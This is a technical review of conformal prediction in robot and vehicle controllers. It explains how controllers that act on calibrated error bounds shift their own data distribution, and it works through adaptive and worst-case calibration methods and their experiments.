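# Closed-loop distribution shift when controllers act on conformally calibrated predictions

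## How a calibrated error bound supports a safety claim, and how acting on it undermines the claim

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for bounding a predictive model's error. The user records how wrong the model was on past cases, chooses a probability, say 90%, and obtains a number that the next error will stay below with at least that probability. The model can be a neural network that nobody knows how to analyse, and the errors can follow any distribution. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), Gammerman, Vovk and others published the first versions in the late 1990s. Control engineers later adopted the method for robots and self-driving cars, which increasingly rely on learned predictions and whose designers want to state a probability of avoiding collisions.

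The guarantee holds only if the next case resembles the recorded ones. A controller that acts on the bound can break this condition by itself. Because of the bound, it keeps a wider distance, brakes earlier or takes another route. It then reaches situations that the recorded runs did not contain, and people nearby adjust to its behavior. A closed-loop distribution shift is a change in the data distribution caused by the controller's own use of the calibrated bound. It is also called endogenous, interaction-driven or policy-induced shift.

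### Two robots

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a self-driving car and a pedestrian as its running example. The car approaches the pedestrian, who may or may not cross the road. The car is the ego agent, meaning the robot or vehicle that the designer controls. A predictor forecasts the pedestrian's position at each time step t from 0 to T. The prediction error at step t is the distance between the forecast ŷₜ and the true position yₜ.

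Now take a robot that moves alone between fixed obstacles and steers by a learned model of its own motion. Given the robot's state x and a control input u, the model f̂(x, u) predicts how the state will change, while the real robot follows some unknown f(x, u). The error is ε(x, u) = f(x, u) − f̂(x, u), and it can be larger in some parts of the room than in others, or larger for violent inputs than for gentle ones. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) studies robots of this kind. Engineers calibrate the robot's errors in the same way as the car's, although the robot's come from inaccurately modeled physics and the car's from another person's choices.

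### From recorded errors to a bound

The errors within one run depend on each other. A pedestrian who is half a metre to the left of the forecast will most likely still be to the left of it a tenth of a second later, so a hundred time steps from one run are nothing like a hundred separate pieces of evidence. The usual remedy is to reduce each run to one number, the error score (the literature says "nonconformity score"), which is the largest error over the whole run:

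- for the pedestrian, S = max over t of ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖;
- for the robot's own motion, S = supremum over t of ‖ε(x(t), u(t))‖.

A bound on the largest error in a run also holds at every step at once, as a safety argument requires. Calibrating each of the T steps separately at a failure probability of α/T and adding up those probabilities works too, but it is wasteful. In a test with simulated pedestrians, 20 time steps and a 95% target, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, found that the step-by-step method covered 99.4% of cases, so its bounds were much wider than necessary. Using the largest error in each run as a single score covered 94.6%, after they scaled the errors so that the last and hardest steps did not dominate the maximum. With 20 steps and a total failure probability of 10%, the step-by-step method also needs at least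 199 recorded runs to give a finite bound, whereas the single score needs nine.

Split conformal prediction, the variant that nearly all of this literature uses, then proceeds as follows.

1. Train the predictor on one set of runs and freeze it.
2. Record N further runs, the calibration runs, and compute the error score of each.
3. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score with rank k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the calibrated quantile, q. If k is larger than N, there are too few runs and q is infinite.

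With N = 199 runs and α = 0.1, the rank is 200 × 0.9 = 180, so q is the 180th smallest score. The first two steps use separate runs because a predictor usually makes smaller errors on its training runs than on new ones, and scores from the training runs would make q too small.

The proof assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Suppose that the 199 calibration scores and the new score are all different. Since every order is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 200. It is at most q exactly when no more than 179 of the calibration scores lie below it, so its rank must be 180 or less. This has probability 180/200, or 90%. For other values of N and α, the probability is k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − α and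 exceeds it by no more than 1/(N + 1). Ties can only raise this probability.

This argument requires only that the new run be exchangeable with the old ones. It assumes nothing about the predictor or the shape of the error distribution.

### What the 90% refers to

Coverage is the probability that a new run's error score is at most the bound, and the target is 1 − α. The proof above treats both the new run and the 199 calibration runs as random, so its guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over calibration sets. If a thousand laboratories each recorded their own 199 runs, computed their own q and tried it on one new run, the bound would hold for about 900 of them. But a single laboratory will use the same q for years, so it would rather know the coverage of that particular q.

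For independent runs with continuous scores, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of a bound's coverage across calibration sets. Here it is Beta(180, 20), which has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.02. Slightly under half of all calibration sets therefore yield a bound with less than 90% coverage, and about 9% yield one with less than 87%. The standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of calibration runs, N, grows.

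A calibration-conditional guarantee addresses the scatter directly by ensuring that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the bound's coverage is at least 1 − α. This requires setting the bound at a higher-ranked calibration score. Lindemann and colleagues give a simple formula that raises the quantile level from 1 − α to 1 − α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)). For N = 199, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives the 198th smallest score, which is nearly the largest, while a calculation from the Beta distribution requires only the 187th. The guarantee assumes that the runs are independent, which is slightly stronger than assuming they are exchangeable.

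Either way, this uncertainty comes from random sampling, and more data reduces it. Controllers that act on the bound create a different kind of problem.

### From the bound to a safety claim

An error bound can keep people safe only if a controller uses it. The margin, r, is the allowance for error that the controller uses, and the simplest choice is r = q. Two kinds of controller come up often.

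The car can use model predictive control. At each time step, the controller finds the sequence of inputs over the next few seconds that minimises its objective while satisfying a list of constraints, applies the first input, and solves the problem again with new observations. If the car must stay at least b metres from the pedestrian, the controller has to keep it at least b + r metres from the forecast position. With b = 0.5 and r = 0.9, that is 1.4 metres. By the triangle inequality, if the forecast is off by at most r, the true distance is at least (b + r) − r = b. Only the first step of each plan takes effect, and Lindemann and colleagues prove that it is enough to bound the errors of the one-step-ahead forecasts over the run.

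A safety filter suits the robot among obstacles. Some other controller, which need not be safe, proposes an input, and the filter changes it as little as possible so that a safety condition holds. The condition uses a function h that is zero or positive exactly in the safe states, for instance the distance to an obstacle minus a required clearance. For a chosen rate γ > 0, the filter requires

∇h(x) · f̂(x, u) + γh(x) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖ r.

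If the right-hand side were zero, the condition would let h shrink, but more and more slowly as it neared zero, so h would never cross zero. The right-hand side adds enough margin to cover the worst case, a model error of size r pointing straight at the obstacle.

In both designs, the composite safety claim combines a statistical bound with a deterministic proof. The bound is P(S ≤ r) ≥ 1 − α, where S is the run's error score and r is the margin. The proof shows that the controller is safe throughout any run in which S ≤ r. Together, they imply that the run is safe with probability at least 1 − α.

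The deterministic half also has conditions. The most important is that the controller must always find an input that satisfies its constraints. Wide margins may leave no such input, and Lindemann and colleagues describe a full solution to this as an open problem. Even if the controller always finds an input, the composite claim requires both halves to apply to the same runs. The deterministic half concerns a controller that uses the margin r, so the statistical half must hold for the runs that this controller produces.

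Coverage is sufficient but not necessary for safety. A pedestrian may stray two metres from the forecast, for example, but away from the car. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calibrated a margin once and kept it fixed in a simulated maze of 17 round obstacles. Coverage under the resulting controller was 66.8% against a target of 90%, yet every run remained safe. A clean safety record therefore does not show that the bound holds. If the bound fails, so does the safety proof, and there is no longer a basis for claiming a 90% probability of safety on the next run.

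### The circle

Engineers compute the margin from calibration runs, so they have to produce those runs with a controller that doesn't yet have it. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses the same planner with a margin of zero. Engineers then compute q from these runs, set it as the planner's margin, and deploy the planner among agents that react to it. The car now swings wide around the pedestrian, who may take this as a signal to cross or may hesitate. Either response can differ from the forecast in ways that did not appear in the calibration runs.

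The margin determines how the controller behaves, the controller's behavior determines the data, and the margin is calculated from the data. In their 2025 paper, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. The proof assumes that swapping a calibration run with the new run leaves the joint probability unchanged. This assumption no longer holds, because the calibration run used a margin of zero and the new run uses a margin of q. Recording ten thousand calibration runs instead of 199 would not help, because it would only estimate more precisely the error quantile of a controller that is no longer in use.

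The same circularity arises for a robot moving among obstacles, even with no other people involved. A larger margin leads to wider detours and stronger inputs, which can change the model error ε(x, u) because it depends on both the robot's location and its input. Lindemann and colleagues similarly observe that what a camera records depends on the robot's location, and therefore on its earlier inputs. If those inputs depend on the calibrated bound, the bound is no longer valid.

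*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) avoids this problem by assuming that the other agents' trajectories come from one fixed but unknown distribution, whatever the robot does. Under that assumption, the controller doesn't affect the distribution, so the composite claim is sound. The claim also holds if the calibration runs come from a controller that already enforces the margin those runs will yield, because then nothing shifts. But the designer would have to know q before recording the runs that determine it.

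Lindemann and colleagues argue that a car with a generous margin drives so considerately that pedestrians hardly change their behavior, so they do not expect the guarantees to degrade dramatically in such situations. This is plausible when the car merely gives people more room on an open pavement, but less plausible at a crossing, where a car that hangs back changes who goes first. Their expectation is also not a proven bound. For safety filters, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues have since proved that inserting the calibrated margin can turn a controller that is safe with probability one into one that is unsafe with probability one.

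Shifts with outside causes are a different problem, though they are also called "distribution shift". Examples are rain, a launch in a new city, and a move from simulated calibration runs to real streets. *When Environments Shift* (2026) considers a change in traffic density. The planner observes the current density, a generative model produces synthetic trajectories for that density, and the planner uses error bounds calibrated on them. This can work because the density does not depend on the margin, so correcting for the new density does not change it. In a closed-loop shift, the correction changes the controller, which can move the distribution again.

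### A worked example

The following example is a made-up illustration, with no experiment behind it and numbers simple enough to check by hand. Let the error score of a run be

S = Z + κr,

where Z is uniform between 0 and 1 metre. Z is the error that the pedestrian's ordinary unpredictability would cause anyway. The term κr is the extra error that the margin provokes, because the pedestrian responds to the wider berth and the predictor does not foresee the response. The constant κ is the loop gain, in general a bound on how much the error score changes per unit change in the margin. Set κ = 0.5, so that each additional metre of margin adds half a metre of error.

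Suppose the designer first calibrates with a margin of zero. Then S = Z, and the score stays below 0.9 metres in 90% of runs, so with plenty of data q = 0.9. The designer then deploys the planner with r = 0.9, and the score becomes Z + 0.45, which lies between 0.45 and 1.45 metres. The score is within the margin only if Z is at most 0.45, which has a probability of 45%. Coverage is therefore half the 90% expected from calibration, even though the designer followed the procedure correctly.

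An unlucky calibration set does not explain the low coverage. With 199 calibration runs, q would vary around 0.9 metres by about 0.02. Coverage after deployment is q/2 in this example, so it would vary around 45% by about one percentage point. Even the largest possible q, 1 metre, gives only 50%. A calibration-conditional guarantee would not help either, because it too applies only to runs with a margin of zero.

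The car still keeps its distance whenever the error stays within 0.9 metres, so the deterministic half of the claim holds. But the composite argument now supports only a 45% lower bound on the probability of a safe run. The true probability could be anywhere from 45% to 100%, depending on which way the pedestrian strays in the runs where the error exceeds 0.9 metres.

For a loop gain between 0 and 1, coverage after the first deployment is (1 − α)(1 − κ), so even a weak response with κ = 0.1 brings it down to 81%. If pedestrians instead became easier to predict when they had more room, the added term would be negative, coverage would rise above the target, and the car would only be more cautious than necessary. The designer cannot tell from the calibration runs which case applies, because all of them took place at r = 0, where the response term vanishes, and they would look the same for every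 value of κ. To learn anything about the response, the designer needs either an assumption about how strongly people or the dynamics can react, or new runs under the new margin. New runs give a new q and so another controller, and Binny and Dixit ask under what conditions this process converges.

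## Planners up to 2023: assuming that others do not react, or correcting online

By 2023, engineers had two ways to avoid this circularity. They could assume that nobody reacts to the ego agent, in which case a single calibration is enough. Or they could drop the separate calibration phase and keep adjusting the margin while the robot runs, based on how often the margin has recently failed.

### One calibration, among people who do not react

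Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues start from the planner in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, which Lindemann, Cleaveland, Shim and Pappas posted in 2022 and published in 2023. The planner makes a new forecast at every time step. Forecasts of the next half-second are usually better than forecasts of the next five seconds, so a single margin for all of them would be larger than the short-range forecasts need. The planner therefore uses a table of margins, where r(τ|t) is the margin on a pedestrian's position at time τ, as forecast at time t. To compute it, engineers run the predictor on every calibration trajectory, record how far the forecast made at t was from the true position at τ, and take the conformal quantile of those errors at a failure probability of α/T, as in the step-by-step method described earlier. With α = 5%, T = 20 and 2,000 calibration trajectories,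 each margin is the 1,996th smallest error.

At time t, the planner looks for the cheapest sequence of inputs that satisfies

c(x(τ), ŷ(τ|t)) ≥ L · r(τ|t)

at each of the next H steps. The function c must stay at or above zero for the robot to be safe, and L limits how fast c can change when a pedestrian's position changes. If c is the distance to the nearest pedestrian minus a required clearance b, then L equals 1 and the constraint is the familiar one of keeping b + r metres from the forecast. By the same argument as before, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − α.

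The theorem assumes that the planner finds a solution at every step. *Recursively feasible shrinking-horizon MPC in dynamic environments with conformal prediction guarantees* (2024) addresses this assumption.

Lindemann and his co-authors ran two simulations with a 95% target. Their predictor was a neural network that models how pedestrians influence each other but not how the robot influences them. With three pedestrians from the crowd simulator ORCA, 498 of 500 test trajectories stayed inside every region computed at time 0. Replanning at each step lowered the average cost of the robot's path to 367.1, from 414 for a robot that followed its first plan. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians and violated the safety constraint in one of 100 runs.

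The CARLA result is weaker support for the theorem than it looks. Each run had 60 planning steps, but the authors had little calibration data and divided the failure probability by 30, so the total over a full run is 10%, not 5%. For each look-ahead time, they used the smallest of the margins computed at different times t. They also let the planner violate the constraint for a penalty, because otherwise it would sometimes have had no solution. The theorem does not cover this modified planner, although one violation in 100 runs is a good record.

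Neither simulation could show what happens when pedestrians react, because the authors tested the planner against trajectories they had collected beforehand. They thought the assumption of no reaction was approximately true in many applications, such as conservative driving, but said it fails when a robot comes too close to a pedestrian. For small shifts, they suggested widening the margins to cover every distribution close to the calibration distribution. They left a thorough treatment to future work.

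The assumption is most credible when the other agents cannot perceive the robot or cannot change course in time, like a train or a thrown ball. It is also defensible among people if the calibration runs included a similar vehicle driven in a similar way. It is least credible at a crossing or a motorway merge, and Binny and Dixit later reported experiments in which one-time calibration failed among reactive agents. How much room the car gives people also depends on r, because a planner that optimises for efficient travel will often pass as close to them as its margin allows.

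### Correcting the margin after every step

Adaptive conformal inference does without any assumption about the data. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed it for forecasts that arrive in sequence, where the truth becomes known after each one. The error score here belongs to a single forecast, and not to a whole run as in the previous section. At step t, the margin is the (1 − α(t)) quantile of past scores. If the new score exceeds the margin, the step is a miss and err(t) = 1; otherwise err(t) = 0. The method then updates its working failure level:

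α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

The target α stays fixed, and γ is a step size (unrelated to the rate γ in the safety filter). With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.045, which widens the next margin, while a success raises it by 0.005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, which matches a 10% miss rate.

The bound on the average miss rate takes three steps to derive.

1. *α(t) stays between −γ and 1 + γ.* No update changes α(t) by more than γ, so α(t) could fall below −γ only by decreasing when it is already negative. But a negative α(t) calls for a quantile above 100%, for which the method sets an infinite margin. An infinite margin cannot miss, so α(t) must rise. When α(t) exceeds 1, the prediction set is empty, every step is a miss, and α(t) must fall.
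2. *Adding up the T updates* gives α(T+1) = α(1) + γ(αT − number of misses).
3. *Rearranging* gives an average miss rate of α + (α(1) − α(T+1))/(γT). Since α(T+1) stays within the range in step 1, the average differs from α by at most (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ)/(γT).

For 1,000 steps with γ = 0.05 and α(1) = α = 0.1, the bound is 0.95/50 = 0.019, so the average miss rate is within 1.9 percentage points of 10%. There can be at most 103 misses, because α(T+1) cannot be lower than −0.05, and there must be at least 81, because it cannot be higher than 1.05. Most of the slack is therefore below the target of 100 misses, where it is harmless. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments, which makes the margin steadier but raises the limit to 121 misses in 1,000 steps.

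The bound holds wherever the errors come from, whether that is a new city, an adversary who knows α(t), or pedestrians who respond to the margin itself. This is useful for closed-loop shift because the designer doesn't need to know how strongly anyone reacts. Gibbs and Candès tested the method without a controller, on stock volatility and on county results from the 2020 US election. It kept coverage over recent data near 90% in both tests, while coverage with a fixed level drifted well away from 90%.

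*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) puts the update inside a model predictive controller. A planner needs forecasts several steps ahead, and it learns the error of a five-step forecast only five steps later. The method therefore keeps a separate working level for each look-ahead time and updates it when the delayed observation arrives. It allows the distribution of the other agents' motion to depend on the robot, which the planner with one-time calibration does not. The safety theorem again assumes that the planner always finds a solution, but in the experiment, where a drone had to avoid a flying frisbee, it did so in only 81 to 84% of runs. A frisbee doesn't react to a drone, so the experiment did not test the closed loop, only how well the margins adapted to a difficult predictor.

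### What a long-run average is worth to a controller

The bound can hold even when every finite margin fails. In a made-up variant of the earlier pedestrian example, the loop gain is 1, so each metre of margin adds a metre of error. The score at each step is S = Z + r, and since Z is positive, the error exceeds every finite margin. When the update runs with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the first three steps are misses and bring α(t) down to −0.035. The margin is then infinite for seven steps, until α(t) is back at zero. The next finite margin fails, nine steps with an infinite margin follow, and the pattern repeats. After 1,000 steps there have been 102 misses, which is within the bound, and the average coverage is 89.8%, all of it from steps with an infinite margin.

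A planner cannot keep an infinite distance from a pedestrian, but it can stop, if stopping is safe, or replace infinity with a large number, as Dixit and colleagues do. This cap on the region is harmless if no error can exceed it, for example because the capped region covers the whole room. With a lower cap, a miss can occur while α(t) is negative, so α(t) can keep falling and step 1 of the derivation fails. Restricting α(t) to the range from 0 to 1 causes a similar problem, so *When World Models Lie* (2026), which applies the update to a learned dynamics model, states the coverage result only for an unclipped α(t).

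*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) tested planners on a simulated robot crossing a scene of pedestrians, taken from overhead video in the Stanford Drone Dataset. One planner, following Dixit and colleagues, steered the robot around adaptive prediction sets. The paper's alternative, a "conformal controller", skips the sets and directly adjusts the planner's penalty for being near people, based on the distance the robot has kept from them.

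| Planner | Time to goal | Closest distance to a person | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | yes |
| Adaptive sets, step size 0.1 | 24.7 s | 0.79 m | yes |
| Conformal controller, step size 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | yes |
| Conformal controller, step size 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | no |
| Always maximally cautious | never arrived | 2.27 m | no |

The adaptive sets led to a collision at each of the three step sizes tested. Sometimes the sets grew too slowly for the robot to swerve in time. At other times they grew so large that the robot had no path left and stopped, and pedestrians ran into it. One bad forecast for a person far away could be enough to block the robot. The pedestrians' movements were replayed from recordings, and real people would presumably walk around a stationary robot, so the test probably overstates the method's collision risk. However, a robot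 that freezes in a crowd also changes how the crowd moves next, and replayed recordings do not include that effect.

Even without infinite margins, controlling the average miss rate over time does not establish the composite safety claim, which requires the error to stay within the margin throughout a run. A 10% miss rate allows two misses in an average run of 20 steps, and they may occur when a pedestrian is close. The designer could set a much lower target rate, such as the 0.25% per step of the ORCA experiment. At γ = 0.05, however, a single miss at the start would then make the margin infinite for the next 379 steps. A smaller γ avoids this but adapts more slowly.

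Gibbs and Candès bound the expected squared difference between the miss probability and α at single time steps, and the bound is small when the environment changes slowly. The result assumes that a hidden state of the environment evolves by itself and determines the data distribution. In a closed loop, the margin influences that state, so the single-step result doesn't carry over and only the guarantee on the long-run average remains. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the online guarantee as weaker than the usual one for this reason, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues list time-averaged guarantees as one drawback of adaptive methods.

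### Assuming that enough caution eventually works

An infinite margin is useless to a robot, so some finite margin has to be enough. Lekeufack and colleagues made this an explicit assumption, and Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) applied it to prediction errors in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*. A policy is "eventually safe" if there are a margin r_safe, a number of steps K and a miss rate α_safe below α such that whenever the margin stays at or above r_safe for K steps in a row, the miss rate over those steps is at most α_safe. The errors are those that occur while the policy runs with that margin, so the assumption already includes the reactions that the policy provokes. Huang and colleagues give the example of a robot that slows down when its predictions fail, which makes the scene easier to predict.

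They update the margin itself, by r(t+1) = r(t) + η(err(t) − α), where η is a step size in the units of the score. Misses push the margin up. Once it has been above r_safe for K steps, misses are rarer than α and the margin stops climbing, so it can never exceed r_safe by more than Kη. Adding up the updates as before, and translating the theorem of Lekeufack and colleagues into this notation, the average miss rate after T steps is at most

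α + ((r_safe − r(1))/η + K)/T,

provided that T is at least K and the margin starts below r_safe. Suppose that r(1) = 0.5 metres, r_safe = 2 metres, η = 0.1 metres and K = 20. The robot can then have 35 misses more than the target allows, or 3.5 percentage points over 1,000 steps.

The assumption holds only if the world doesn't react too strongly. In the pedestrian example with a loop gain of 0.5, a margin of 2 metres causes 1 metre of extra error, and ordinary unpredictability adds at most another metre. The total error therefore never exceeds the margin, and r_safe = 2 works. With a loop gain of 1, no value of r_safe works. The assumption is much weaker than assuming that nobody reacts, but the designer has to justify it using what they know about the robot and its surroundings. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that a safe decision isn't guaranteed to exist. Huriot and Sibai still found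 the assumption useful for several agents that forecast each other's paths, in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024).

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated highway with four lanes and 50 other cars. A predictor estimated how near the closest car would be three steps later. If the estimate plus the margin passed a threshold, the controlled car switched from a fast policy to a cautious one. Each run ended after 40 seconds or at a collision. At the speeds used in training, 20 to 30 metres per second, runs lasted 33.6 seconds on average with the fast policy and 38.7 with the switching policy. When the permitted speed rose to 50 metres per second, the averages were 13.3 and 34.9 seconds, but the switching policy drove at about 25 metres per second, compared with 36 for the fast policy.

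The authors also gave the margin to a reinforcement learning policy as an extra input and let it learn how to respond. That policy lasted 20.1 seconds in the fastest setting. They suspect that training included only small margins, so the policy never learned how to respond to large ones.

Huang and colleagues write that the switching policy satisfies the assumption by design. This is true only if the cautious policy makes errors rarer, and that policy was itself a trained neural network. The guarantee also covers forecast errors, not collisions, which still occurred.

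### Switching to a learned backup

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, April 2026) presents the current form of this approach, Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi). It is designed for robots that steer by camera images, where engineers cannot easily write down a safety function such as h, so a neural network learns one from data. The network assigns each state a safety value, which is positive if a backup policy should be able to keep the robot safe from there, and estimates the value that each possible action will lead to. An ordinary learned filter lets the task policy act as long as the estimated value is above a fixed threshold, and otherwise hands control to the backup policy. A fixed threshold is unreliable in states where the network has seen little data. The filter itself can lead the robot into such states, because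 the task policy did not visit them when it produced the training data.

ACoFi replaces the fixed threshold with an adaptive one. After each action, it recomputes the safety value from the new image and compares it with the estimate made before acting. The error score is the amount by which the estimate was too optimistic, or zero if it was too pessimistic. Adaptive conformal inference turns the past scores into a margin, and the task policy may act only if its estimated safety value exceeds the threshold by that margin. When recent misses make the margin infinite, a planner would have no feasible plan, but ACoFi can still switch to the backup policy.

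The method guarantees that, in the long run, the task policy's actions lead to a safety value below the threshold in at most a fraction α of all steps. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. They also state the bound as a fraction of only the steps that the task policy controls, but this does not follow from their proof. Steps with an infinite margin count as successes in the average, so with α = 0.1 the task policy could act in one step out of ten and violate the threshold every time it acts. The method also does not certify the backup policy, which is only the safest one that the network has found.

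In the first experiment, a simulated car had to reach a goal by driving past two obstacles, in 16 runs of about 600 steps each. With random disturbances to speed and steering, the learned safety value was below the threshold for an average of 17.8 steps per run under the task policy alone, 3.4 with a fixed threshold and 2.4 with ACoFi. Without disturbances, the average was 1.2 steps with the fixed threshold and zero with ACoFi, but ACoFi used the backup policy about twice as often.

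The differences were larger in a harder test, where a car had to avoid fixed and movable obstacles using only images. Out of 1,000 steps, 287 were unsafe under the task policy alone, 140 with a fixed threshold and 20 with ACoFi at α = 0.1. The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with ACoFi, so most of the lost performance came from having a filter at all. The learned safety value determines which steps count as unsafe, so the filter is evaluated with the same network that guides it. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) identifies another shortcoming of the standard update, which can limit the frequency of violations but not their frequency and cost together.

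## 2024: calibrating against the worst state the controller could visit

Adaptive methods widen the margin after it has failed. An alternative is to choose, before deployment, a margin large enough for every situation the controller could steer the robot into. Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Perceive With Confidence* for robots that detect obstacles with a camera, and they coined the term "closed-loop distribution shift".

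The robot walks through a room with chairs it has never seen. A pretrained neural network called 3DETR turns each depth image into a set of boxes that should contain the chairs, and a planner steers around the boxes. The errors in the boxes depend on where the robot stands, since the network may locate a chair less accurately from an unusual angle. If engineers enlarge the boxes to cover the errors recorded along one planner's paths, the planner takes other paths and the camera views the chairs from other positions, where the errors may differ.

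### One score per room

The repair changes what counts as a data point. Instead of a run, it is a whole environment, here a room with its furniture. Let e(s, E) be the smallest distance by which all boxes predicted from viewpoint s in room E must grow on each side to cover every obstacle visible from s. The room's error score is the worst case over a set 𝒱 of viewpoints:

S(E) = max over s in 𝒱 of e(s, E).

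Engineers compute this score for N rooms and take the calibrated quantile q as usual. The robot then enlarges every box by q. The guarantee follows in three steps.

1. The rooms are independent draws from one distribution, and S(E) depends only on the room and the frozen network. The scores of the calibration rooms and of a new room are therefore exchangeable, and the new score is at most q with probability at least 1 − α.
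2. Whatever planner the robot uses, it visits some of the viewpoints in 𝒱. The largest error along its path cannot exceed the largest error over all of 𝒱, which is S(E).
3. So with probability at least 1 − α, the enlarged boxes cover all visible obstacles at every moment of the run.

Only step 2 involves the planner, and that step holds for any planner, including one that engineers choose after seeing q. The loop gain is zero by construction because the score does not include the margin r, unlike the score Z + κr in the pedestrian example. The errors the robot meets still change with the planner, but they stay below a bound that does not depend on it.

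Mei and colleagues use a calibration-conditional guarantee with δ = 0.01. With 400 rooms and α = 0.15, this requires the 357th smallest score, instead of the 341st for a marginal guarantee. They treat sensor noise as a property of the room, so each draw of a room includes a draw of the sensor's error at every viewpoint. This works less directly for noise that varies over time.

Obstacles that are hidden or out of range don't count towards the score, so the planner must stay out of space the camera has not yet seen. It must also reject any movement after which a collision would be unavoidable. If the planner does both, every run with a correct map is safe, so the probability of a safe run is at least 1 − α.

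### How the map filter recovers free space

In simulation, q was 0.75 metres. A chair half a metre wide becomes an obstacle two metres wide even if the network locates it perfectly, and a few such chairs can close off a room eight metres across.

The robot recovers much of this space by combining views. At each update, it keeps a spot marked as occupied only if the old map and the new image both show it as occupied. In an invented example, a chair extends from 3.0 to 3.5 metres along one wall. From the door, the network places it between 2.6 and 3.2 metres, which becomes 1.85 to 3.95 after enlargement. From the other side of the room, the network places it between 3.3 and 3.9, which becomes 2.55 to 4.65. The overlap, from 2.55 to 3.95 metres, still contains the chair but is 1.4 metres wide instead of 2.1. The overlap is narrower because the two predictions differ, so combining views would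 recover nothing if the network made the same mistake from everywhere.

Taking the overlap is safe only because the bound covers all viewpoints at once. If a single image misses part of a chair, the overlap loses that part permanently, even if later images are correct. A margin that held for 85% of individual images would therefore suit this filter poorly, since one bad image in a run is enough to cause this loss.

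### Testing in simulated rooms

Mei and colleagues simulated a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, in 8-by-8-metre rooms, each with one to five randomly placed chairs and a goal about 7 metres away. They calibrated on 400 rooms with a permitted failure rate of 15% and tested on 100 new ones. They mainly compared their method with a baseline that also used conformal prediction, but bounded the misdetection rate averaged over rooms and viewpoints. Bounding this average required an enlargement of only 0.05 metres.

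With the worst-case margin, the robot had no collisions in the 100 rooms. The share of runs with a misdetection, where the map at any point showed part of an obstacle as free space, stayed below the permitted rate at every rate tested, while the baseline exceeded it every time. Retraining the network on 100 further rooms before calibration lowered the worst-case margin to 0.65 metres. An uncalibrated rule that enlarged boxes more where the network reported low confidence led to misdetections in 67% of runs and collisions in 3%, compared with 7% and none for the worst-case margin. However, the uncalibrated rule reached the goal more often, in 97% of runs against 90%.

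The comparison with the averaged baseline doesn't isolate the effect of the shift in viewpoints, because the baseline also controls error per view rather than over a whole run. Even if the robot visited viewpoints exactly as often as the calibration did, a 15% error rate per view would add up over a run. If errors at different views were independent, only 44% of five-view runs would be free of errors. The paper doesn't include a baseline calibrated on the largest error along each run of a fixed planner and then tested with a new one, which would have isolated the effect of the shift.

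### More misdetections, fewer collisions

An experiment in the appendix comes closer to isolating it. The planner weighs the cost of the path so far against the estimated cost of the remaining distance to the goal. Mei and colleagues raised the weight on the remaining distance from 1 to 10 and changed nothing else. To measure the shift, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the states the robot visited and those in the calibration set, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

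| Margin | Weight | Divergence | Runs with a misdetection | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over viewpoints | 1 | 2.09 | 54% | 14% |
| Averaged over viewpoints | 10 | 2.72 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst viewpoint | 1 | 1.48 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst viewpoint | 10 | 2.04 | 2% | 0% |

In this experiment, the baseline's misdetections rose by ten percentage points, but its collisions fell from 14% to 2%. This contradicts the paper's statement, when it introduces the experiment, that the baseline is not robust to a larger shift, "leading to higher collision rates". The paper later remarks, correctly, that a simple change in the planner can greatly alter the baseline's safety rate, but here the change improved it.

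With 100 rooms per row, the fall in collisions is better supported than the fall in coverage. A difference between 14 and 2 would rarely arise by chance, but one between 54 and 64 easily could if the rooms were drawn separately. The experiment therefore gives only modest evidence that the larger shift reduced coverage, and fairly good evidence that coverage and safety can change independently. A map error causes a collision only if the robot walks into the part of the obstacle missing from its map. The higher weight may have produced routes that avoided those places, but the experiment did not test this.

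Two further tests fit this reading. With a single chair directly between the start and the goal, where an error matters most, the baseline missed the 85% safety target. With chairs scattered at random, it avoided collisions in 95 to 99% of rooms at permitted failure rates from 5 to 20%, meeting every target despite its inaccurate maps. (At a permitted rate of 15%, it was safe in 99% of rooms in that test, which is hard to reconcile with the 14% collision rate in the table above.) But the baseline's 2% collision rate depended on one planner setting, and no bound on its errors would show in advance that another setting produces 14%.

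### On a walking robot

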